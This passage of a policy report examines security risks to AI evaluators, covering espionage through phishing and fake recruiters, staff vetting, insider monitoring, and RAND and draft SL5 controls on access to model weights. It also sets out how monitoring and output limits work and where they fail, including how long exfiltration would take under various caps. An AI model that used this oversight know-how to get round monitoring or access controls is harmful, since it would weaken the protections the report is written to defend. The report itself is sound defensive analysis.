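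The senders' identity is less certain. Proofpoint noted Chinese-language traces in the group's earlier campaigns, but could not link the attack to a particular state's goals with high confidence. It thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. OpenAI relied on an unnamed "credible source" and called the group a "suspected China-based adversary", which does not necessarily mean the Chinese government. The group's earlier targets were mostly political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, which fits a government's interests better than a commercial rival's.

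Other campaigns with the same program used bait that would suit a university. Cisco's security research team, Talos, found a conference registration form and a research paper abstract among the decoys. Academics regularly receive files like these and have to open many of them. Universities and nonprofits also usually publish their email addresses, which makes their staff easy to reach. Proofpoint found that almost all the addresses in the SugarGh0st campaigns were publicly available.

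Suspected Russian hackers have also targeted policy researchers. In May 2025, someone posing as a senior US State Department official invited Keir Giles, an expert at the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, to a consultation and tried to get his login details. Google and Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates digital spying, traced the attempt to a group with possible ties to APT29, according to Digital Watch's *Chatham House analyst targeted in phishing attack*. Many experts believe APT29 works for Russian intelligence.

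Neither campaign is reported to have targeted an AI evaluator, but both methods would suit one, because evaluators regularly hear from people reporting problems with a model and from officials who want advice. Staff can check an unexpected invitation by calling the official's department on a number they already have, and can open unknown attachments on a computer that has no access to their work.

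### Fake recruiters

Governments have warned for years about a slower method. In July 2022 the heads of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, and the FBI said that people working on AI or advanced research probably had know-how that interested the Chinese Communist Party. A year later MI5's chief said that suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain, some through LinkedIn, according to City AM's *MI5 boss warns British businesses over Chinese spying risk*. Nobody has published how many of those approaches succeeded.

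In November 2025 MI5 warned Parliament about two online profiles. The UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK* says they belonged to headhunters who worked for Chinese intelligence officials and tried to build relationships with people who had sensitive information. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said economists and think-tank consultants had received similar approaches, SecurityWeek reported. The Chinese embassy called the allegations "pure fabrication and malicious slander", according to PBS's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*.

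The most detailed warning came in June 2026 from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. It was their first joint bulletin of this kind and concerned thousands of job adverts, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. The Five Eyes' *Safeguarding Our Secrets* explains how Chinese military intelligence uses such adverts:

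1. An officer or helper poses as a consultancy, think tank or recruitment firm and advertises for analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork. The recruiter ranks applicants by how likely they are to have access to sensitive information.
2. The recruiter holds any interview online and may ask about the applicant's government contacts.
3. The applicant writes a trial report on a topic such as defence or international trade.
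4. The recruiter says that the client needs more privileged information, and usually moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging app at some point.
5. The recruiter pays from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, and may offer more for more sensitive material.

By the time the recruiter asks for anything secret, the applicant has already done some work and perhaps taken money for it. Many academics and freelancers write paid reports for clients, so the early steps would seem normal to them. The bulletin lists academics and think-tank employees among the people at risk because they may have indirect access to government information. It doesn't mention AI models or evaluators, but a request for a short paper on how developers test their models would not look strange to an evaluator.

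The agencies add that even unclassified facts can be useful to a spy who combines them with better information. The Discord group that got into Claude Mythos Preview similarly combined a contractor's login with details from an unrelated data breach.

The recruiters in the bulletin target nationals of the five countries and claim to be outside China. An evaluator that treated foreign nationality as the warning sign would therefore miss this method. A better warning sign is a client who stays anonymous and keeps asking for non-public information.

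Outsiders can't check much of this. The agencies say that some recruits have faced prosecution or lost their jobs or security clearances, but the bulletin names no cases. News reports such as ABC News' *Five Eyes alliance warns that China is targeting personnel* (2026) repeat the bulletin's account without adding independent evidence. The method is probably real, because the five agencies agreed on the details and have sources that nobody else has. It remains unknown how often the method works or whether anyone has used it on AI researchers.

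### Research funded by a spy agency

On 30 September 2026 MI5 published a warning about the China General Technology Research Institute, which funds academic research. More than 100 academics based in Britain had contributed to projects it funded, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). The projects covered AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding a message inside an ordinary file or object). MI5 said that the institute's main purpose was to improve the spying technology of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The Chinese embassy denied the accusation.

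MI5 accepted that many of the academics had acted in good faith. *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (Stan, 2026) reports that some may not have known the institute was paying for the project.

The academics did research that benefited their sponsor, which is different from theft. The published reports of the alert don't mention anyone handing over a developer's secrets or having access to an unreleased model. The alert is still relevant to a developer that works with universities, because a sponsor can ask about unpublished work and find out who has access to what. The developer can ask a research group to declare its funders before giving it access, but the group can't declare a sponsor it doesn't know about.

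The alert may also change how academics behave. Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to do something that a person knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to help a foreign intelligence service. Academics who keep working for the institute will now find it hard to claim they didn't know. Jarvis wrote to the heads of all British universities to make sure that staff ended any relationship with the institute.

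None of these warnings comes with a court judgment, unlike the case of the former Google engineer.

### Has a foreign service attacked an AI evaluator?

No government or company appears to have said publicly that foreign intelligence services target evaluators and academics. The closest cases are the two attacks on METR in 2026, and METR's account suggests that criminals were responsible.

In March, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud computer. AI had written the app that controlled the agents, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login check. A thief asked one of the agents for its API key, then used it to spend about $600,000 worth of credit on public models over three weeks. METR suspects that the thief found the app by searching lists of newly registered websites for apps like it. The traffic didn't stand out because METR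 was used to heavy traffic during evaluations, and no bill alerted METR because it had received the credit for free.

In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to be after money and may have wanted access to frontier models. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried lists of stolen passwords and sent phishing messages to staff. METR turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated.

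The endpoint the attackers tried led to a database where METR had accidentally put some output from private models. A bug could have exposed the data, but METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug, which an independent researcher later reported.

METR doesn't accuse any state, but a criminal who gains access to an unreleased model could sell that access to a foreign intelligence service.

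Google said in one of its quarterly threat reports that it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by "advanced persistent threat" groups, the industry's term for skilled, patient hackers who often work for governments. It had frequently seen companies and researchers around the world try to copy its models through queries. The report is some evidence that states were not attacking models directly, but Google would not normally see an attack on an evaluator's email.

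The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no attacks have happened. The public hears of an attack only if the evaluator notices it, someone works out who was responsible, and someone decides to publish. Each of these steps often fails. Hackers read an American bank regulator's email for 20 months before anyone noticed. Proofpoint studied the SugarGh0st emails closely but couldn't confidently name a state behind them. A researcher who wrote a paid report for a fake consultancy may never learn who the client was. Evaluators have also usually promised developers confidentiality.

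Suppose that foreign services had attacked ten evaluators, and that each attack had a 5% chance of becoming public with a state's name attached. The chance that the public would have heard of none of them is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

So the silence would be more likely than not even after ten attacks. If each attack had a 30% chance of becoming public, the chance of silence after ten would fall to about 3%, and the silence would be good evidence that there had been fewer attacks. Nobody knows the true rate at which attacks become public, but the lower rate seems more realistic for small organisations with few security staff.

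The lack of reported attacks isn't evidence of secret ones either. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical and that it is hard to tell which.

### Weapons inspectors and anti-doping agencies

Spies have targeted independent inspectors in other fields. On 13 April 2018, Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague, next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Dutch defence ministry said the officers had a rented car with equipment in the boot for breaking into Wi-Fi networks. The Netherlands expelled them and, that October, made the case public. Russia denied the accusations.

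At the time, the OPCW was dealing with the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Britain blamed Russia for the first, and Western governments blamed Russia's ally, the Syrian government, for the second. Dutch officials said the officers also planned to travel to a Swiss laboratory that analyses samples for the OPCW. If so, the operation also targeted the inspectors' contractor.

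The World Anti-Doping Agency had fared worse in 2016, after an investigation it commissioned accused Russia of running a state doping programme. Hackers used a phished password to get into its database through an account created for the Rio Olympics, and published athletes' confidential medical records. In October 2018 the US Department of Justice charged seven Russian military intelligence officers, including the four from The Hague, over attacks on anti-doping bodies and other organisations. The department said the campaign had exposed information about some 250 athletes from almost 30 countries.

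According to the indictment, officers travelled abroad when hacking from Russia didn't give them enough access. At an anti-doping conference in Lausanne in 2016, they got into a hotel's Wi-Fi and then a Canadian official's laptop, which their colleagues used to enter the Canadian agency's network. The indictment is only an accusation, but it describes the operation in unusual detail.

AI evaluators have several of the same weaknesses. They hold confidential information from several organisations, their staff travel to conferences, and they use accounts created for a single test, much like the Rio account. An evaluator can reduce the risk by sending staff abroad with laptops that hold no test data or logins to unreleased models.

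The motives are less alike. The inspectors were investigating Russia or its ally, so Russia had a reason to find out what they knew or to discredit them. Most joint evaluations test American companies' models, and the results don't implicate foreign governments in wrongdoing. The anti-doping hackers published what they took, but a service that broke into an AI evaluator would more likely want to steal secrets and would have a strong reason to keep the theft quiet. The attack could therefore stay hidden for much longer.

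CAISI is a partial exception because its mandate includes looking for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, as Hurel and colleagues note. It has also tested a Chinese model jointly with AISI. A foreign company could lose customers over a damaging finding, so its government might want to see the results early or cast doubt on the testers.

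## How are evaluators' staff vetted, and what can vetting catch?

A foreign intelligence service that can't break into an evaluator can try to recruit someone who works there, or get its own person hired. Employers try to prevent this by vetting people, or checking their backgrounds before giving them access. AISI and CAISI require government security clearances for some posts but not all. Private evaluators usually can't get clearances for their staff on their own initiative, so they have to rely on ordinary background checks.

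### AISI

Britain has a basic check for everyone who works for the government, and several levels of clearance above it. The table shows the main ones. The checks and review periods come from the government's guidance *National security vetting*, and the residence periods from AISI's *Careers* page.

| Level | What it examines | Usual UK residence | Longest time before a review |
|---|---|---|---|
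| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Identity, right to work, employment history, and convictions that a person still has to declare | Not stated | Not stated |
| Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) | All of the above, plus a security questionnaire, employers' records, older convictions and MI5's records | At least 2 years | 10 years, or 5 for some contractors |
| Security Check (SC) | All of the above, plus credit and financial history | At least 2 years | 10 years, or 7 for some contractors |
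| Developed Vetting (DV) | All of the above, plus a full review of finances, a detailed interview and interviews with referees | At least 10 years | 7 years |

Everyone who joins AISI must pass the BPSS, which the employer carries out itself. AISI also strongly prefers people who could get a CTC, according to *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, a July 2026 job advertisement. Some posts need higher clearance, such as SC for the engineer in that advertisement, who would help protect AISI's research platform. AISI's *Research Scientist*, an advertisement for a post on chemical and biological risks, asks for people who can get DV, which largely limits the job to British nationals.

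AISI doesn't appear to say which level a person needs to use an unreleased model. If a tester had passed only the BPSS, nobody would have checked MI5's records, so AISI might not learn that MI5 already suspected them. AISI could ask for more, because the government's guidance lets a department require an SC for anyone who could do as much damage as a person with regular access to secret material, even if they never see any. Someone with a login to a model with reduced safeguards might well be able to do that much damage.

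AISI would lose recruits if the rules were stricter. It can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, but a researcher who moved to Britain last year usually can't get even a CTC. According to the engineer's advertisement, an SC normally requires five years' residence, which is longer than the requirement on the careers page. The residence rules probably exist because British investigators can't easily check what someone did abroad.

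Clearances also take time. The government's vetting service aims to complete 85% of CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85% of DV cases within 95 days. It has fallen far short of both targets in the past, completing only 7% of DV cases on time in April 2022 and 15% of CTC and SC cases on time in September 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023).

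More recent figures are not public. When an MP asked in November 2025 for the average time at each level, the minister Dan Jarvis replied only that the service was meeting its targets (Parallel Parliament's *Vetting* (2025), a republished parliamentary answer). Developers sometimes give AISI less than a week with a model, which is too short to clear someone for that test even at the target speed, so AISI needs enough cleared staff before the model arrives.

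### CAISI and NIST's foreign researchers

CAISI employs only US citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. (By the end of September 2026, NIST had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

Beyond citizenship, the checks depend on the job. In an advertisement for a specialist to test models' hacking skills, NIST accepts only applicants who already hold a TS/SCI clearance, which covers top-secret material and restricted intelligence. In another, for a job on the team that assesses frontier models, NIST mentions no clearance but asks for a drug test, a confidential financial statement and a finding that the applicant is suitable for federal employment. People hired for these two jobs could plausibly work on the same unreleased model.

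Hiring people who are already cleared saves CAISI a long wait. A top-secret clearance takes 243 days on average, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. But requiring an existing clearance limits CAISI to people who have worked in or near national security, and few of them are likely to be experts on AI.

Federal employees often start work before their checks are finished. About 80% of people going through vetting can begin after a preliminary decision based on their forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees federal vetting, had data from only about half of agencies and gives no figure for CAISI.

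CAISI also works with people it doesn't employ. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites guest researchers and nonprofits to collaborate, and it isn't clear whether the citizenship rule covers them. Guests outnumber employees at NIST as a whole. Its Maryland headquarters has about 3,200 visiting associates and 2,800 employees, and its Boulder site has 940 associates and 560 employees, according to Physics Today.

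In early 2026 NIST appeared to be restricting foreign guests. According to researchers who spoke to Physics Today, a laboratory director told staff on 4 February that non-citizens could stay for no more than three years, including time already spent there (*NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens*, 2026). NIST's acting director would also have to personally approve each foreign researcher's agreement, starting with people from countries NIST considered high-risk, such as China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela.

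NIST did not put any of this in writing at first. On 6 March the acting director told staff by email that there was no ban on any nationality and no time limit. Boulder Reporting Lab (2026), the local news site that broke the story, found that NIST had not restored the contracts it had already shortened, and that some foreign researchers were leaving anyway.

The reports are mainly about physicists, and CAISI's employees are all citizens, so the dispute probably changed little for AI testing. NIST is still working out its rules for guests. It has advertised for a manager to turn its research-security guidelines into "enforceable institutional controls", which suggests that at least some of the guidelines are still advisory.

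### METR, Apollo Research and Irregular

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that METR checks the backgrounds and references of people it hires, but not what the background check covers. New employees also get one-to-one training in which they practise deflecting questions from a colleague who plays someone trying to get confidential information. The training seems well suited to a nonprofit whose staff talk to journalists, officials and competing developers.

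METR has also paid for some outside scrutiny. Its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) contains an auditor's examination of the platform on which METR runs its tests. In a Type 1 audit, the auditor judges whether an organisation's security controls are sensibly designed as of a given date, but does not test whether they work over a period of months, which requires a longer Type 2 audit. In September 2026 METR was advertising for a chief information security officer to lead a separate security team (*Chief Information Security Officer*).

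It is less clear how Apollo Research and Irregular screen their staff. A developer would have to ask them, and could require particular checks in the contract. It should also ask about subcontractors and temporary testers, who may have passed only a basic check or none. The login that strangers used to reach Claude Mythos Preview belonged to a worker at a contractor, and nothing public shows how that contractor vetted its workers.

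### Why private evaluators can't check more

In Britain, people can get a security clearance only if their work for the government or an industry partner requires access to sensitive information, assets or equipment, according to the government's guidance *United Kingdom Security Vetting*. For a defence contract, the Ministry of Defence's project team starts the process, not the company (Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026)). The United States also requires a government agency or an approved contractor to sponsor each person. A nonprofit that tests a model under a private agreement with its developer has no such sponsor, so it can't have applicants checked against an intelligence service's files.

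Private employers can hire investigators to vet applicants, but the law limits how they do it. In California, home to METR and most leading US developers, an employer that hires another company to write an investigative report on an applicant must explain the inquiry in writing, get the applicant's written permission and offer them a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a US Senate committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). The law allows such checks, but an applicant who was a spy could read the report and learn what the investigators knew.

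Employers also generally can't turn away applicants for being foreign. US federal law generally forbids them to reject people because of their national origin, and Britain's Equality Act counts nationality as part of race. Both laws make exceptions for national security, but a nonprofit with no government contract might struggle to use those exceptions.

Nationality is a crude test, since foreign spies also recruit locals. Just Security recommends looking at people's behavior, such as continuing business with a foreign government's agents or regular travel to a country of concern. US rules on exporting military technology already allow companies to screen foreign employees this way. An evaluator could ask everyone in a sensitive role the same questions, regardless of nationality, although a spy would presumably lie.

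### University researchers

Academics work for universities, which usually check a new employee's identity, qualifications and right to work but have no reason to investigate whether that person can be trusted with an AI developer's secrets. If a developer gives a research group a login, the professor in charge may decide which students and visitors can use it, and some of them stay for only a few months. In October 2026 Digital Science warned that short-term researchers' ties to other institutions may fall outside US disclosure rules. The company sells research-security products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

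Research institutes can require stricter vetting for particular posts. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, advertised a research job that required eligibility for Developed Vetting (DV), a UK security clearance, and asked applicants for their current nationality and nationality at birth. Few groups that test a model for an academic paper could require clearance, because they have no government post to attach it to.

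### Developers' own staff

Developers face the same legal limits as METR when they vet employees, though little is public about how they do it. They also depend heavily on foreign talent. About 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to a 2023 estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Just Security cites.

Just Security proposes that developers match the checks to what each employee can reach:

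- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of official lists of restricted people.
- People who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous biological, chemical or cyber abilities, would also face questions about their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards would get the most thorough checks, covering matters such as foreign influence and money troubles, and repeated throughout their employment.

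Most of the evaluators' work would fall in the middle group. An evaluator that can have safeguards switched off, as AISI can, might belong in the top group. If a developer questions its own testers about their foreign contacts, it would make little sense to give the same model to outsiders who had passed only a reference check.

The US government may soon help AI developers, but not outside evaluators, vet their staff. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with AI companies, and listed help with vetting as one possible benefit. The government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation. Just Security describes the offer as being for AI companies and doesn't mention the nonprofits that test their models.

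### Why a good check still misses people

Vetting works best on things that records can reveal, such as a conviction, a large debt, a job the applicant made up or a mention in MI5's files. Hostile insiders are hard to find because they are rare and try to look ordinary.

Suppose that 500 people have access to developers' secrets and one of them is working for a foreign intelligence service. A check catches half of such insiders and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

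499 × 0.05 ≈ 25 innocent people flagged

The check flags the insider only half the time. Even when it does, it also flags about 25 honest people, and the employer can't tell who is guilty without a much closer investigation. The employer would lose the honest people if it dismissed everyone flagged, and would keep the insider if it treated every flag as a false alarm.

Passing the check is only modest evidence of honesty, since it lowers the chance that a particular person is the insider from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 950. A stricter check would catch more insiders but usually flag more innocent people too, and a small evaluator that loses a good biologist to a false alarm may have nobody else who can do the work.

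These numbers probably understate the benefit of vetting, because it also deters some spies from applying. But vetting doesn't prevent honest mistakes, which caused many of the incidents described earlier. For example, the METR researcher whose app exposed an API key could have passed any check in the table.

### Cleared people who leaked

Some of the most damaging leaks in American history came from people who had passed the government's strictest checks. When Ana Montes joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, the entry check didn't catch that she was already working for Cuba. She became the agency's leading analyst on Cuba before the FBI arrested her in 2001.

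The CIA may have been right to clear Aldrich Ames when he joined in the 1960s. He began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, when he needed money. He then passed two lie-detector tests and, while earning a government salary, paid $540,000 in cash for a house. The FBI arrested him in 1994.

Jack Teixeira, a young IT worker in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, held a top-secret clearance and shared classified documents with friends on Discord, where the Mythos group also met. He apparently wasn't acting on anyone else's behalf. The Air Force's inspector general found that people in his unit had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job, and that some failed to report all they knew. In 2024, a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

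These cases don't show how often vetting fails. Millions of Americans hold clearances and very few are known to have leaked, but the number who leaked without being caught is unknown. The three people in these cases were all American citizens, so CAISI's citizenship rule would not have excluded them.

### Watching people and limiting what they can reach

The US government now runs automated checks of cleared staff's records throughout their employment, which it calls continuous vetting. This has largely replaced re-examining them every few years. An arrest or a sudden debt can raise an alert long before the next review would have been due. In Britain, a formal review of an SC clearance can be up to ten years away, although the department may hold one sooner.

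Alerts help only if somebody follows them up. The number of American cases waiting for investigators to resolve an alert rose from about 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. An alert about someone's debts also wouldn't reveal that they had started copying files. To detect copying, an evaluator has to log what its staff do and have somebody read the logs. Just Security advises developers to record everything employees ask internal models and everything the models answer, because a model can produce sensitive information that was never in a stored file.

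Monitoring also provides repeated chances to catch an insider, while an entry check happens only once. If an evaluator had a 5% chance each month of noticing an active insider in its logs, it would have a 46% chance of doing so within a year and a 71% chance within two (1 − 0.95^12 and 1 − 0.95^24). The 5% figure is invented, and a patient spy who did nothing unusual would be harder to catch.

Limiting access can help even if nobody identifies the insider. In the example of 500 people, suppose only ten can use a particular unreleased model. If the employer chose the ten at random, there would be a 2% chance that the insider was among them. A spy would try to join that group, so the risk would be higher, but the spy would have to ask for access and give a reason.

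Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators and developers "assume breach", designing their systems as if an intruder were already inside. METR, for example, lets only the researchers on an evaluation query the model. This rule limits what could be lost through a spy, a careless colleague or a stolen password. But it also leaves fewer colleagues able to check the results, and an evaluator with only a few experts in a subject may have to give most of them access.

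## What do security standards say about who may touch the weights?

An evaluator decides which of its staff may query a model, but the developer controls access to the weights. The usual guide for developers is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) based largely on interviews with 32 experts, many of them from AI companies or national security agencies. One of its authors, Dan Lahav, runs the evaluation contractor Irregular. None of the guide's access rules mentions people who test models, but some of its rules for other third parties would cover them, and the strictest would bar them from the weights entirely.

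### Attackers and levels

RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, and each security level should stop one more class than the level below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
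| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee's access |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million and a state's help |
| SL5 | The few operations that matter most to the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

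The resources in the last row come from *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the top security level.

The experts also estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company with basic security. They gave a crime syndicate a 60–80% chance of bribing an employee or winning one over, but a 20% chance or less of getting a spy hired. They put the chance of getting a spy hired at 40–60% for a routine state operation and more than 80% for a top-priority one.

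RAND points out that a recruiter needn't admit to working for a foreign state. The recruiter can tell someone who wants AI companies to be more open that helping would serve openness, and tell someone who wants AI to slow down that helping would slow it. Both opinions are probably common among people who test models for a living, so evaluators may be easier to approach this way than the average employee.

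Two other methods on the list matter for evaluators. Attackers can find an extra copy of the data that the owner guards less well than the original, or they can go through a supplier. Hackers based in China, for example, used a login stolen from a subcontractor to break into the US government's personnel office and reach tens of millions of records from security-clearance forms.

### RAND's rules for the weights

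At SL1, RAND asks for little more than basic access controls. The developer can keep the weights with an ordinary cloud provider, but gives access only to the groups of staff who need it and logs which account used the weights and when. There is no limit on the number of copies or the number of people with access.

At SL2, the developer keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops. It must either prevent stray copies or search for them regularly. The whole development team may have access, but each person needs a hardware security key. SL2 isn't meant to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level.

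SL3 is meant to stop them, so its rules are much tighter. The developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make copies of their own. An authorised copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Even authorised staff may not read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND suggests three ways for them to work with the weights anyway:

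- **A certified service.** The security team checks that people can't easily abuse it to extract the weights. A service that takes in text and returns text is one example.
- **A machine with limited output.** Researchers can run any code they like on the weights, but very little data can leave.
- **An isolated room.** Researchers can do anything with the weights, but the computers have no outside connection and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out.

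At most 100 people may use the machine with limited output, 50 may use the isolated room, and 20 may make copies of the weights. Nobody gets permanent access. Evaluators would presumably count towards these limits, and AISI has roughly 100 employees, so it could reach the 100-person limit by itself.

The output limits are less settled. In one of RAND's examples, each researcher can output 1 gigabyte a month, with up to 50 accounts. A thief would need 12 years to take the 144-gigabyte compressed copy of a trillion-parameter model described earlier with one account, or about three months with all 50. Another example keeps total output in a year below 1% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 10 gigabytes, less than the 12 gigabytes a year that a single researcher could output under the first example. A developer would have to work out its own limit, and RAND advises leaving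 a wide margin because a thief may not need every weight at full precision.

SL3 also calls for an insider-threat programme. The developer checks the background of every employee, screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems again every six months, and trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed something worrying before the arrest.

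At SL4, the weights stay inside a protected setup, which can be a single machine or an entire data centre. Hardware limits total outgoing network traffic to perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year. The earlier example of a 10-gigabyte daily cap would allow 3,650 gigabytes a year. One or two people cannot get in without further approval. For staff with direct access to the weights, the developer runs a programme like the one the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons.

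SL5 requires the developer to keep the weights either on a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave by any route, or in sealed hardware that can run and fine-tune the model but can't release the weights. It also requires armed guards at the site and doesn't let anyone work alone. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

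The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The limits of 100, 50 and 20 people are therefore a compromise between opinions, and nobody has tested whether, say, allowing 60 people in the isolated room would be noticeably less safe than allowing 50.

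### What RAND says about outsiders

RAND calls for outsiders to test a developer's security. At SL2, an accredited outside organisation must try to break into the system. At SL3, the developer hires an elite outside team and gives it the system's design and code, an employee's login, and any other access the team requests that would allow a new kind of test. Testers with more access find more problems, which is also the reason for giving model evaluators deep access.

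The rules on access to the weights themselves are much stricter. The SL3 rule is "No third-party service has access to the weights." The word "service" probably refers to outside software and suppliers. If so, the rule would not stop a visiting researcher from using one of the developer's own machines, although a cautious security team could read it more broadly. The SL4 rule is clearer: "third parties are never allowed access to weights or the protected setup".

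Another SL3 rule is more relevant to how evaluators work today. Any supplier whose staff could reach weights or other sensitive material must show that its security matches the developer's. The rule would seem to cover an evaluator that holds logins to unreleased models or lists of a safeguard's weaknesses. If Anthropic had applied this rule strictly to its contractors, it might have found the weakness that let strangers use Claude Mythos Preview for two weeks. But small evaluators would struggle to comply, since SL3 also calls for a security team of at least two dozen people. In July 2026, METR was still planning to hire its first full-time security engineer.

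### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes engineers from AI companies. The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's security chief and Irregular's chief technology officer. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft's 43 controls therefore concentrate on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

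The developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, smaller "Weight Enclaves" would hold the weights. Only code that the developer has tested and digitally signed could run in an enclave, and nobody could write or change code while working there. Hardware would limit how much data could leave. Training the model, running it, and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) would all take place in an enclave.

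The buildings would follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. They would have no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and no windows except where safety codes require them. Each entrance would have two sets of interlocking doors, and shielding would stop radio signals from leaking. The company's own security chief could approve the building, though Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether that would provide meaningful assurance compared with government approval.

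The developer would also assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, and people at all five levels would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US clearances. Only people at the top level could enter the secure areas unescorted, and only in pairs. Everyone else, including suppliers, would need a top-level escort at all times, and the developer would log everything they did. The draft is more flexible than RAND's SL4 rule because an evaluator could at least enter with an escort.

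An evaluator's researcher is unlikely to get more than that. From the third level up, staff accept limits on outside jobs, and at the top level they also accept restrictions after they leave. A METR researcher already has an outside employer and may test a competitor's model the next month.

The draft's rules on incoming data would cause evaluators a different problem. The developer would quarantine all outside data and screen it for attacks on the model before letting it through. Thiergart and colleagues specifically include evaluation data and prompts, and they count attempts to get past a model's safeguards as a kind of malicious code. An evaluator who tests safeguards would bring many such attempts. The filter would stop them, and the developer's reviewers would have to examine them and let them in. The reviewers would therefore see the tests before they were run, which matters if the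 evaluator wanted to keep them secret so that the developer couldn't prepare for them.

### Secrets that don't fit in an enclave

An enclave does little to protect algorithmic secrets, which also exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore proposed a separate five-level scale for these secrets, built on the levels for weights. A developer that thinks spies are more likely to target its weights might reasonably choose level 4 for the weights and only level 2 for the secrets.

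Their main principle is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know all of it. At level 3, a developer formally classifies its information, divides its network into separate parts and runs an insider-threat programme. At levels 4 and 5, it may have to restrict where its researchers travel and whom they talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these levels to interfere with everyday work even more than the equivalent levels for weights, because the secrets are part of that work.

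Compartmentalisation conflicts with some evaluations more than any rule about weights does. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR saw confidential information about several aspects of four companies' work. At a compartmentalised developer, few employees would see that much. The developer could still give an outsider that much access, but it would have to make an exception to the principle that protects its secrets.

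### What developers have promised

No law requires American developers to meet any of RAND's security levels. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), which compares ways to regulate AI security, notes that some companies have made voluntary commitments, but that competition and inconsistent approaches raise doubts about whether these are enough.

In 2025, the three leading developers' security commitments took different forms. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a security standard, ASL-3, meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders. It excluded state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended particular RAND levels for particular dangerous abilities.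 OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required stronger security for models with "High" capability and described the kinds of protection needed, but did not name a RAND level.

Anthropic's exclusion is the most relevant to deep testing, because an outside researcher with access to the systems that process the weights would apparently be the kind of insider that Anthropic did not promise to stop under ASL-3.

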